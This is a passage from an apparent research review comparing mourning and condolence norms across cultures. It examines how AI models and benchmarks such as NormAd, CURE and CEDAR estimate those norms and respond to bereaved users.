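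This custom is common but not universal. If these cultures were a random sample, the share in which relatives do not handle the body could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 21%. The exceptions include many of the places where people use chatbots most. White and colleagues call industrialised societies outliers because undertakers there usually prepare the body and relatives rarely help. A chatbot that told a man in Leeds to wash his father's body would be recommending what relatives do in most of the world's cultures, but it would probably startle him unless he were Muslim and already expected to do it.

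The coders used only the best-described version of each culture's rites, which can hide disagreement. They listed the Hausa of West Africa as one of four cultures in which relatives don't see the body. For *Perceptions of child death in Jigawa State, Nigeria* (2022), Andersen, Shittu and colleagues held focus groups with 20 women in a largely Hausa and Fulani area. The women described how people there wash and wrap a dead child, but contradicted one another about who was supposed to do the washing.

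Paul Rosenblatt, Patricia Walsh and Douglas Jackson coded ethnographies of 78 societies for *Grief and Mourning in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (1976), the classic comparison of grief itself. People cried after a death in 72 of the 73 societies with enough information. The exception was Bali, where the anthropologist Unni Wikan later described mourners who worked hard to stay cheerful because they thought sadness was bad for their own health and other people's.

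Crying in mourning is close to universal, but it doesn't always go with solemnity. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Indigenous South American groups who sing and dance with joy at the burial of a young child while also crying. Frequent crying also doesn't establish that people think mourners ought to cry, since an ethnographer who sees tears has recorded only what people do.

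People agree less about whether to say the dead person's name. According to White and colleagues, Rosenblatt's team found a taboo on speaking it in 46 of their 78 societies (60%). But one bereaved parent in *Consoling the Bereaved* complained, "People don't acknowledge my child existed." Avoiding the name, a courtesy in most of Rosenblatt's sample, might have hurt this parent further.

### Sharing the sorrow or softening it

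Condolences differ even between rich Western countries. *Focusing on the negative* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2014) reports four studies of how Americans and Germans express sympathy. According to Stanford News (2015), 525 students took part. American sympathy cards had less negative and more positive content than German ones, and Americans said they wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did.

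Next, students imagined that an acquaintance's father had died. Americans felt less comfortable than Germans about sending a card with mostly negative content. Koopmann-Holm (2013), the dissertation on which the research draws, gives "words will not lighten a heavy heart" as an example of such content. The difference in what people wanted to avoid accounted statistically for part of the difference in which cards they were comfortable sending.

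In the last study, an experiment, students in both countries either pushed negative images away or pulled them closer, then chose a card. In each country, those who had pushed the images away were less likely to choose a negative card. This supports the idea that avoiding bad feelings leads people to choose brighter cards. It also counts against treating the choice as a fixed national rule, since a laboratory exercise shifted it.

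All of this concerns what people like to send. A follow-up, *What constitutes a compassionate response?* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), reported that Americans judged the positive cards more compassionate and Germans the negative ones. If bereaved Germans feel the same way, a chatbot trained on ratings from Americans could seem evasive to a German widow when it steers her towards happy memories.

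Hernandez and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 students in Mexico and 59 in California. They asked the students for the most compassionate way to respond to someone who has just lost a loved one, and coded whether each answer involved sharing the mourner's feelings or experience. The students also picked the more compassionate face in each of 300 pairs of blurry faces. The researchers averaged each student's choices to produce a picture of what that student thinks compassion looks like.

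| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to avoid negative feelings, compared with feelings in general | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Answers about sharing the mourner's emotion | 16% | 3% |
| Answers about expressing love or kindness | 40% | 41% |
| Sadness in the averaged face (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Every difference in the table except the one for love and kindness was too large to put down to chance. The differences would still be a poor basis for grading a model's answers. About five in six of the Mexican students did not mention sharing emotion. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would want to avoid negative feelings more than a randomly chosen Mexican only about 64% of the time. The students also answered in different languages, and *compasiva* may not bring to mind quite the same face as "compassionate".

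Set phrases are easier to test than attitudes. A Spanish speaker can write *lo acompaño en su dolor* ("I accompany you in your pain") by convention, without having any view on whether compassion means sharing emotion. A tester can check that a model knows the phrase and doesn't translate it word for word in a letter to an English family, who might find it confusing.

### Where restraint is good manners

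The Chinese phrase about restraining grief fits a wider pattern. *Taiwanese family members' bereavement experience following an expected death* (Liang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 studies with 2,011 participants. Mourners often hid their feelings, both to keep the peace in the family and to stay connected with the person who had died. The reviewers want professionals to accept this as normal in Taiwan. In one of the studies, however, funeral rites that led people to suppress their individual emotions also helped them express emotion collectively.

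The review left out sudden deaths and the deaths of children, and most of the studies were about families of cancer patients. Its findings may not apply to a mother in Taipei whose son has died in a motorcycle accident.

*The New ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Guidelines in Japan* (Killikelly, Hasenöhrl and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 professionals, mostly doctors, who described mourners as unwilling to look weak or trouble other people. One told of a friend since primary school who did not want contact for about a year after her mother died. The friend could talk to her husband and child, who were *uchi* ("inside"), but not to people who were *soto* ("outside"). She may have been grateful not to hear from friends, whereas Faye, one of the mourners in the British etiquette study, lost a friendship because the friend never got in touch.

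Some of these professionals also thought that hiding grief makes it last longer. They may be right, but people who are coping well have less reason to see a doctor, so professionals probably see restraint mostly in people for whom it hasn't worked. The study included no interviews with bereaved people, who might have defended restraint.

The women in Jigawa told Andersen and colleagues that a visitor should offer prayers, that too much talking is bad and that nobody should speak ill of the dead or ask what killed the child. The researchers then had to ask relatives about the deaths of 42 children, because they were studying how families report such deaths. None of the relatives cried, though 11 fell into long silences. Most did not name a cause of death, perhaps because they felt they shouldn't or because they didn't know it.

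Local rules can be specific. One imam explained that a child has no sins and needs only a minor prayer, while for an adult, people ask God to forgive his wrongdoing. A model that drafted a prayer asking God to forgive a dead two-year-old's many sins would have mistakenly given a child the prayer meant for an adult.

Many of the women also described death as an act of God that comes when a person's time is up. Some of the bereaved parents in Ontario felt insulted by much the same idea, phrased as "It was God's will". The women were explaining death to a researcher, so their remarks don't prove that hearing that phrase would have comforted them. But a test that forbade the phrase worldwide would penalise a belief that is common in Jigawa.

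These mourners all show little grief in front of visitors, so a foreigner might find them alike, but they want different things from those visitors. The Jigawa women expected people to come and pray, while the Japanese friend didn't want anyone to come. Expectations about showing grief also differ. *Anthropology of Infectious Death* cites the anthropologist Maurice Godelier's contrast between southern China, where people show no sadness at a deathbed, and the Baruya of Papua New Guinea, who grieve loudly.

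### How long mourning should last

Traditions also differ on when a mourner should return to ordinary life. The German and Chinese figures below come from *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* (Licht-Handler, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and the Nigerian entry comes from Andersen and colleagues.

| Tradition | Expected period of mourning |
|---|---|
| Germany | One year, the *Trauerjahr* |
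| Some Chinese traditions | Up to three years for a parent or child, with some rites for life |
| Jewish law | Seven days at home, then lighter restrictions up to 30 days, or about a year for a parent |
| Islamic law | Three days for most relatives, four months and ten days for a husband |
| Jigawa State, Nigeria | Shorter for a child under three than for an adult, if people mourn the child at all |

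Such periods mostly govern conduct, such as what the mourner wears, whether she goes to parties and when she may remarry. They are a poor guide to feeling, since the same women who described shorter mourning for small children said that losing a child hurts as much as losing an adult. A chatbot that knew the custom would therefore be wrong to offer a Nigerian mother less sympathy because her child was small.

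People within a tradition also disagree about how long mourning should last. In the *Analects*, Zai Wo, a student of Confucius, suggests one year is long enough to mourn a parent. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade before the customary three years were up. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead. After Zai Wo has left, Confucius complains that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms.

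Psychiatrists need to know a culture's mourning norms more urgently than guests do, because a diagnosis can depend on them. The World Health Organization's manual of diseases now includes prolonged grief disorder, which a clinician can diagnose only if intense grief has lasted at least six months and clearly exceeds what is normal in the patient's culture. Ten months of intense grief could therefore count as excessive in one place but be expected in another. Killikelly and colleagues point out that these norms may not be obvious to the clinician.

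### What people say to bereaved parents

Differences between societies would be manageable if everyone within a society agreed, and on some points they nearly do. For *Consoling the Bereaved*, Calderwood and Alberton interviewed 20 bereaved parents and 11 people who worked with the bereaved in Windsor, Ontario. All 31 said insensitive remarks were unhelpful, and their examples matched those in an earlier American study of six parents, sometimes word for word. Parents had heard "You can have another baby" and "It's been six months, aren't you better yet?" One acquaintance claimed to know what a parent was going through because she had lost her own mother.

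The paper also cites a study in which 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice and attempts to play down their feelings near the bottom of a list of kinds of support. They preferred people who were present and willing to listen. A tester could reasonably mark down "Get over it" in any North American item.

Parents agreed less about gentler suggestions. One said that friends' attempts to distract her worked only sometimes. Several found work helpful because it gave the day a routine, but another listed the question "When are you going back to work?" among the hurtful things people had said. A parent could welcome returning to work as their own decision and still be offended when someone else suggested it.

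Calderwood and Alberton coded 170 sympathy cards from Hallmark's website to explore whether people learn bad condolences from them. None of the cards contained the word "death" or "died", while "comfort" appeared 84 times and "peace" 72 times. Some cards suggested that better times were only days away, and one included a prayer that sorrow would be "short-lived". Only six passages acknowledged that grief can take a long time.

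The cards only partly match the remarks. Parents particularly disliked advice, but only 12 of the 170 cards advised the bereaved or told them what to expect. The researchers also could not tell whether the people who made the remarks had ever read such a card. The cards and the remarks may both simply reflect the North American preference for the positive that Koopmann-Holm and Tsai found.

A more basic flaw in using cards as a guide to tact is that mourners don't choose them. A card sells if the sender feels comfortable signing it. A model that learned condolence from greeting cards would learn what people like to send, which is the kind of condolence the Ontario parents had already received often.

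### One community, many wishes

Mayland, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the ‘Culturally Informed Ecological Model of Grief’*, provide the best recent evidence on whether a tester could get a better answer key by dividing a country into communities. In 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 121 bereaved people in England, including people of Bangladeshi, Black African, Pakistani, Chinese, Indian, Black Caribbean and Polish background. Researchers from the same communities helped run the sessions, in the participants' preferred languages.

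Some mistakes were clearly about a group's norms. About six hours before an Indian woman's father died, a hospital chaplain sent the Hindu family a visitor who they realised was an imam. She thought the chaplain had chosen him because he was brown like them, and found it upsetting and a little insulting. The hospital could have avoided this by asking the family's religion, without knowing anything about her personality.

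Visits were harder to judge. A Somali group spoke approvingly of how people gather after a death, bury the person and bring food for those who have travelled. But a Pakistani woman was angry when a crowd of relatives arrived about an hour after a death. She held back her feelings and didn't cry, sure that everyone was staring and wondering why. Another woman thought such visitors came out of obligation and to be seen, and had no interest in listening to her.

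People could expect a widow to grieve more or less than she did. When a Sikh woman wanted to move on and have a child after her husband's death, others thought she was being too hasty. A Pakistani woman was told that she must not be very sad, because she had been married for only ten years. Both reactions may have relied on norms that people thought everyone accepted.

Several men reported that people expected them not to cry. A chatbot that followed this norm would fail them, as it would fail Jerry, who hid his grief for his pet.

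Mayland and colleagues found that some British Pakistanis dislike early visitors, even where visiting is the custom. They chose participants for variety, so their study can't be used to estimate what share feel this way. A tester can therefore predict from "British Pakistani" in a prompt that visitors will come, but not whether the mourner will be glad to see them.

### When a joke is too soon

Standards of taste also change over time. Americans once found it shocking for a widow to go to the cinema a month or two after her husband's death, but few would notice now. Standards for jokes can change within weeks.

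At a celebrity roast in New York on 29 September 2001, the comedian Gilbert Gottfried said that he couldn't get a direct flight to California because the plane had to stop at the Empire State Building first. Somebody shouted "Too soon!" Gottfried then won the audience back with a notoriously filthy joke. They had objected to a joke about hijacked planes less than three weeks after the attacks, but they didn't mind vulgarity.

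*The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), by Peter McGraw, Lawrence Williams and Caleb Warren, measured how such reactions change. It used jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which reached the American east coast on 29 October 2012 and killed more than a hundred people. The jokes came from a Twitter account that pretended to be the storm. In one, the account boasted of blowing the roof off an Olive Garden restaurant and offered everyone free breadsticks.

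Over about 100 days, the researchers asked people how funny they found the jokes. Ratings fell to a low in mid-November, roughly two weeks after the storm, then peaked in early December, about five weeks after it, and had fallen again by early February. McGraw and his colleagues explain this with the theory that people laugh at a "benign violation", something that seems both wrong and harmless. In their account, the destruction was still too painful to seem harmless in November, and by February it was so remote that the jokes no longer seemed wrong enough to be funny.

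If this is right, jokes become less funny after the peak but continue to become more proper. In a made-up illustration, the sting of a joke, *s*, starts at 1 on the day of a disaster and fades to 0. Its funniness is *s*(1 − *s*), so it needs some sting to be funny but not too much, and its propriety is 1 − *s*.

| Sting | Funniness | Propriety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
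| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first and last jokes are equally unfunny, but one would offend people and the other would only bore them. A tester who measured taste by laughter would score both the same, so raters need separate questions about whether a joke is funny and whether it is acceptable.

An answer key should not treat the five weeks as a waiting period. The jokes were about a storm and a restaurant roof, and the raters were not chosen for having lost someone. Strangers could take years to accept a joke about a particular victim. The victim's mother might never accept it, or she might tell it herself on the evening of the death.

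### Which norms can have a fixed answer

The findings so far suggest dividing norms into three groups: those that hold nearly everywhere, those that hold within one society or community, and those that apply to only one person. The same behaviour can fall into all three. People cry after a death almost everywhere, but societies differ on whether they should do so in front of visitors. Individual mourners also differ in whether they want to hear that it's all right to cry.

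| Reach of the norm | Example of a test item | Can the answer be fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-universal | A mourner asks whether it is strange to cry, or to want to see the body | Yes, almost anywhere |
| Society-specific | A guest asks what a Hausa family will expect him to say after a child's death | Yes, if the item states the community, the occasion and the time since the death |
| Person-specific | A widow asks for help answering a friend who keeps mentioning her husband | Only if she has said what she wants |

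Test questions about near-universal mourning norms are the least useful, although their answers are the safest. A reply that called crying or wanting to see the body abnormal would be wrong in nearly every culture that Rosenblatt's and White's teams coded. But current models are unlikely to make that mistake often, so testing for it would hardly separate tactful models from tactless ones.

Society-specific norms are the best material for an answer key, provided the questions are about what people expect. Chentsova-Dutton and Maercker (2019), in *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress*, imagine three Chinese people who have each lost a relative. One cleans the grave and makes the traditional offerings, another visits the graveyard without making them, and the third rejects ritual altogether. All three could still describe the traditional rites fairly accurately. A tester can therefore set one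 correct answer for what is traditionally expected, but would be wrong to use it for a question about what to say to the third mourner.

Even a question about what people expect needs evidence that they share the expectation. The evidence for the taboo on asking what killed a child comes from 20 women in one part of one Nigerian state, and the Japanese account comes from 14 professionals. Both are good sources for a draft item, but as with the Jewish rule about silence, a tester should check each item with more local people before marking any model wrong.

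With person-specific norms, a tester can often identify wrong answers without being able to specify a single right one. Suppose the woman whose relatives arrived within the hour had typed into her phone, "They're all staring at me because I'm not crying." A short reply might comfort her, and so might a question about the person who died or an excuse she could use to leave the room. Raters could reasonably disagree about which is best, but they should have less trouble rejecting a reply that explained the local custom of weeping or told her everybody had come because they cared.

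## What models know about norms in different societies

An answer key for society-specific norms is useful only if models sometimes get the answers wrong. Leading models come closer to the average US opinion on everyday behaviour than almost any American does. They do much worse at estimating how one society differs from another. Hardly any tests so far are about death.

### Closer to the average than any American

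*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses human data from the 2023 repeat of Price and Bouffard's grid, in which 555 Americans between them rated 555 scenarios. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario on a scale from 0 to 9. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's own ratings had. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give, GPT-4.5 was still more accurate than 553 of the 555 people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96% of participants.

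The comparison favoured the models because they were estimating an average while the participants were giving their own opinions. If half a group rates humming in a lift 2 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 5. Everyone is off by three points, and a model that answers 5 is more accurate than all of them. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are also estimating a shared standard. That is probably true of some people, but others may be reporting what bothers them.

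A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compared six models with 320 people on the same task and the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each act were either right or wrong, even when the question was about the average. But different people made different mistakes, so pooling their estimates improved them greatly. Combining people and models worked best. Pooling the models' estimates alone helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A tester who uses three model judges to mark condolences should therefore not count their agreement as three independent opinions.

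The grid doesn't include funerals, but one of the church results suggests how a model might misjudge them. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private and possibly disruptive activity. Funerals also include reading, singing and talking as part of the service, so a model could similarly mistake a eulogy for disruptive conversation.

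### Two ways to get ninety societies wrong

The main cross-cultural test uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey of 90 societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios, 15 of which take place at a funeral. The scale ran from -2.5 to 2.5, and each model answered every question five times.

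A model can understate or exaggerate the differences between societies, and it can also be wrong about which societies are stricter. The researchers measured these errors separately. For each scenario, compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A value below 1 means the model makes societies too alike. The cross-cultural correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1, measures how well the model orders societies from less to more accepting.

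Suppose three invented societies rate using a phone at a funeral, and two invented models estimate their ratings.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | -2 | -1 | 0 | | |
| Cautious model | -1.4 | -1.0 | -0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Backwards model | 0 | -1 | -2 | 1 | -1 |

The survey averages have a standard deviation of 1 and the cautious model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, so its compression is 0.4. It gets the order right but estimates the gap between A and C as 0.8 points instead of 2. The backwards model gets the size of the differences right but their direction wrong, so it would mislead anyone travelling from A to C.

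The real models had both problems. The last column below shows how well each model ordered the 150 scenarios within each society, averaged over all 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

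The high figures in the last column are weak evidence of cultural knowledge. Ratings vary far more between behaviours than between societies, so a model could give all 90 societies the same list of ratings and still do well on this measure. The models did poorly on the cross-cultural correlation, which is the stricter test. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations only to between .26 and .40.

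A user could correct the cautious model's estimates by multiplying each one's distance from the middle by 2.5, but doing the same to the real models' estimates would make them less accurate. The multiplier that minimises squared error is the correlation divided by the compression, which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the cautious model but about .27/.49 = 0.55 for GPT-5, based on its averages over all scenarios. GPT-5 understates the differences between societies, but its estimates correlate so weakly with how strict the societies actually are that shrinking those differences further would reduce its error. The low correlations are therefore a more serious fault than the compression.

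Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents, as in the American study, where GPT-5 came closer to the average rating than 99% of respondents did. In an average society, GPT-5 came closer than 55% of respondents, and this figure ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, coming closer than 82% of respondents in an average society. The two surveys used different scales and scenarios, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but GPT-5's drop from 99% to 55% is large.

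### Kissing is easier than talking

The models were much better at ranking societies on some behaviours than on others. Averaged over the ten situations, GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was .62 for kissing on the mouth and .58 for flirting. It was .28 for laughing out loud, about .2 for crying, .16 for arguing, .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking.

GPT-5 was more accurate about behaviours that people often call vulgar, such as kissing and flirting. Eriksson and colleagues noticed this pattern, registered it as a hypothesis before testing the other three models, and confirmed it in all three. Whether people called a behaviour inconsiderate made almost no difference to accuracy. This may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training data contain more about them. The researchers call this interpretation provisional because the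 test included only 15 behaviours.

If the pattern holds at funerals, it is bad for mourners, because the models barely told societies apart on the kinds of behaviour guests are likely to ask about. A guest is more likely to ask a chatbot whether he may chat before the service or leave his phone on than where kissing at a graveside would cause most offence.

The study gives no separate results for funerals, and its supplement breaks down accuracy by behaviour but not by situation. Funerals could be easier for models than other situations because guidebooks and etiquette columns describe funeral customs at length. They could also be harder, because the models' correlations were lower for scenarios on which societies differed less, and societies would differ little on arguing at a funeral if nearly everyone condemns it. The data include the 15 funeral scenarios, so researchers could settle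 this without a new survey.

The models were also poor at estimating change. The researchers asked them to estimate each rating as it would have been 20 years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those measured between the two surveys. Except for wearing headphones, whose growing acceptance is well documented, the estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not clearly related to the measured changes. Gemini's correlation was .35. A model that estimates change this poorly might easily present outdated mourning customs as current.

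### Asking in Arabic

Models might do better if researchers questioned them in each society's own language. Eriksson and colleagues tried this with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The cross-cultural correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the models' underestimation of variation between societies shrank by 22% to 69%, depending on the model. To check whether the extra variation was accurate, they asked each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using a country's own language brought the variation closer to the surveyed differences in only two of the four models.

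Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Their answers differed, but none of the models reproduced the differences when asked in either English or Arabic. On a measure where 1 means the differences were fully reproduced, the models scored between -0.02 and 0.10 in English and between -0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. An Algerian widow who writes to a chatbot in Arabic may get advice about Arab customs in general, with nothing specific to Algeria.

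When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings did not match actual American norms especially well. Depending on the model, survey data from 3 to 23 other societies were closer to the default ratings than the American survey data were.

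*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found a related bias in moral values. Models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. In the norms test, errors were also smaller for more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios.

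The norms a model applies when a user names no society could matter more in practice than its knowledge of particular societies. Someone who types "My father died this morning, what do I do first?" probably won't think to mention that he lives in Lagos.

### Yes, no or neutral

The questions in the benchmark *NormAd* are closer to requests for advice than questions that ask for a number between -2.5 and 2.5, which people rarely put to a chatbot. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) collected etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 write short stories around them. After filtering, 2,633 stories remained, each ending with a question about whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The right answer for Egypt is "no",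 because guests there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. The right answer is "neutral" when a story neither follows nor breaks the country's norm.

The stories leave out where they take place, so the tester can choose whether to give the model just the country, the country plus a broad value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the rule itself. With the country and the value, even the best models scored below 60%, while people scored above 90% in a small check covering India, China and South Korea. With the rule, the best models still scored below 82%, while people scored 95.6%. A model given the rule doesn't need to know the custom, so its remaining mistakes come from failing to apply the rule to the story. Models did worse when the right answer was "no" or "neutral", which may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the character does.

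These were models from 2024 or earlier. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, tested seven small open models on the same stories. The models scored 43% to 51% without the rule and 64% to 71% with it, while always answering "yes" would have scored 36%. The researchers then gave pairs of models the rule, let them criticise each other's answers and had a larger model settle any disagreement. Some pairs reached about 80%, roughly what the larger model scored by itself. These results suggest that a chatbot advising a funeral guest should look up the local rule before answering, then check that it has applied the rule correctly.

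None of NormAd's four categories (basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving) is about death. A story about gifts could still touch on mourning, since white chrysanthemums are funeral flowers in Japan and would be an awkward gift for a hostess. A tester could also write stories about mourning in the same format. In one, Musa might visit a couple in Jigawa whose baby died yesterday, pray with them and ask what the child died of. Judging by what women there told researchers, the correct answer to whether Musa behaved acceptably would be "no".

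### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can guess "no" for Musa without being able to explain why. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) therefore asked ten models to explain their answers to NormAd's questions in two to four sentences. GPT-5 scored each explanation for "coverage", which means including every essential part of the rule. The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest.

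Vo and Koyejo also wrote 3,766 questions about norms specific to an ethnic group, religion, region or other subgroup, and scored whether models' explanations reflected the subgroup's norm or only a general one. No model scored above 0.58. This failure is especially relevant to mourning, where describing someone as Jewish can be too broad because the answer may change if they are Orthodox.

Asking a model to explain its answer can show whether it was right by luck. A model might correctly tell Daniel to wait in silence during his shiva visit, but explain that silence is always kind to a mourner. If Daniel followed that reasoning, he would wrongly stay silent even after Miriam, the mourner, spoke to him.

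Low coverage doesn't prove ignorance. An Orthodox visitor who has kept silent at a dozen shiva houses may be able to say only that this is how people do it, much as the Hadza bow makers did about their bows. The judge, GPT-5, also makes mistakes. Three people scored a sample of 400 answers, and their scores correlated with GPT-5's at .72 to .81, depending on the measure. They strongly disagreed with it on 78 answers. Vo and Koyejo give no example about death, either in the stories from NormAd or in their own questions.

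### White lanterns

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark built to test emotional responses. The paper opens with a scene with white lanterns, which people in East Asia associate with funerals. People elsewhere may find the same scene peaceful or even festive. A model that missed the difference could suggest white lanterns as cheerful decorations for a birthday party in Taipei.

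The benchmark has 1,166 text items and 400 items with images in each of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Each item describes a situation and asks which of 14 emotions someone in it would feel, and at least five native speakers of each language chose the answers. In one item, relatives kiss one another on the cheek when they meet after months apart. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers mostly chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment.

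Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 47.3% on text and 41.1% with images. Random guessing would score about 7%. Scores were generally higher in English than in Japanese or Swahili. Putting the instructions in the same language as the item didn't reliably raise scores. On Japanese items with images, for example, Google's Gemma 3 scored 30% with Japanese instructions and 44% with English ones.

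These scores are low partly by design, because Dai and colleagues kept only items on which languages seemed to differ. To find those items, they had three language models predict an emotion for each language, and they discarded any item for which the predictions were the same in every language. Human raters would therefore never have seen a cultural difference that all three models missed. If the models predicted sadness at every burial, for example, the benchmark would leave out a burial where mourners try to stay cheerful, as Wikan observed in Bali. The seven languages are also a rough substitute for cultures, since the benchmark has one Arabic answer for both Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

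Apart from the lanterns, none of the published examples is about a death. The 14 emotions include sadness, pain, relief and sympathy but not grief, so a rater who thinks a widow would feel grief has to pick a related emotion instead.

### Why a good prediction is not a good reply

Newer models may know more. Eriksson and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 in preparing their paper but did not test them on the survey. The earlier results give little reason to assume steady progress on this task. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both compression and cross-cultural correlation, and GPT-5's average error on the American scenarios was larger than GPT-4.5's. Differences in settings may explain some of this, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only two models known to have reasoned, also had the highest cross-cultural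 correlations, but four models are too few to show that reasoning made the difference.

A model that predicted every average rating perfectly could still send the newly widowed Anna a list with a rocket emoji, because it might not apply that knowledge when it isn't asked for a rating. It also couldn't infer from the average what Anna herself wants.

People who write to a chatbot about a funeral may also want to know what will happen after a mistake. *Beyond Right and Wrong* tested models on what people expect to happen after someone breaks a norm, and found that the models underestimated how readily people try to repair the situation. People expected about as much compassion from strangers as from those close to the person who had broken the norm, whereas most models predicted that compassion would decline with social distance. If a man calls the widow by the wrong name in front of everyone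 and asks a chatbot whether her family will ever speak to him again, the chatbot might give him a gloomier answer than the family would.

Researchers could also test what models write. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* proposes comparing free-form answers to a dilemma by whether they offer the same solution. This could work for the man who got the name wrong, since most people would probably tell him to apologise. It would work less well for a widow who writes only that the house is very quiet, because she hasn't asked for a solution.

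## How models respond to the bereaved

If a widow tells a chatbot that her house is very quiet, it might ask about her husband, list grief counsellors or remark that time heals. Few studies have tested which of these responses models give. Grief is the subject of one prompt in 12 in a study of Claude, one case in 19 in an audit of mental health advice and some of the posts in a study of misplaced cheerfulness. It is also one topic in seven in a test of emotional support. Other tests cover politeness, white lies or life in wartime but barely cover mourning, so their results apply to bereaved users only by analogy.

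### Advice nobody asked for

The widow has not asked for help with anything, so a good reply might contain no advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can hold back advice. It gave 49 models invented conversations on seven topics, including grief and loneliness, with 30 scenarios for each. GPT-5.5 played the person in distress for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several kinds of behaviour. The leading models did worst on "advice restraint", knowing when not to give advice.

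Models that improved on other tasks did not reliably respond better to the bereaved. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points. The average over all nine kinds of behaviour fell by only 0.32, and advice restraint accounted for 0.27 of that. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its advice restraint score by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level, so it could evidently hold back advice but didn't do so by default.

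These figures combine grief with the six other topics. Models wrote the scenarios, played the mourners and did the scoring. The criterion also suits some mourners better than others. Anna asked what she had to do in the week after her husband's death. She needed a list, and a model that only listened would have let her down.

When someone does ask for advice, models seem to treat grief differently from illness. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, including an ordinary bereavement three weeks after a spouse's death. The researchers wrote this case from the viewpoints of a clinician, a relative and the bereaved person. They followed each version with a general request for recommendations or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They ran each prompt three times on each model, which produced 1,845 replies to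 the bereavement case.

In answer to the general request, the models recommended an average of 5.0 treatments or resources for the bereaved person, compared with 11.8 across all 19 cases. They seldom treated the grief as a disorder. Of the 246 replies that mentioned therapy for complicated, or prolonged, grief, 211 said it was not needed yet or would be needed only if the grief persisted. However, 54% of the replies to the general and therapy questions recommended supportive psychotherapy, although the researchers had included the case as one in which treatment was probably unnecessary. On a scale from -3 to +3, 29 of the models rated supportive therapy 2.8 and no therapy 1.8.

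The audit also covers how models hedge their advice and whether they refer people to a professional, but it does not score warmth or tone. Two replies with the same five recommendations and the same caveats would get the same result, even if one opened with a kind sentence about the dead man and the other with "Here are five options."

### When cheerfulness misfires

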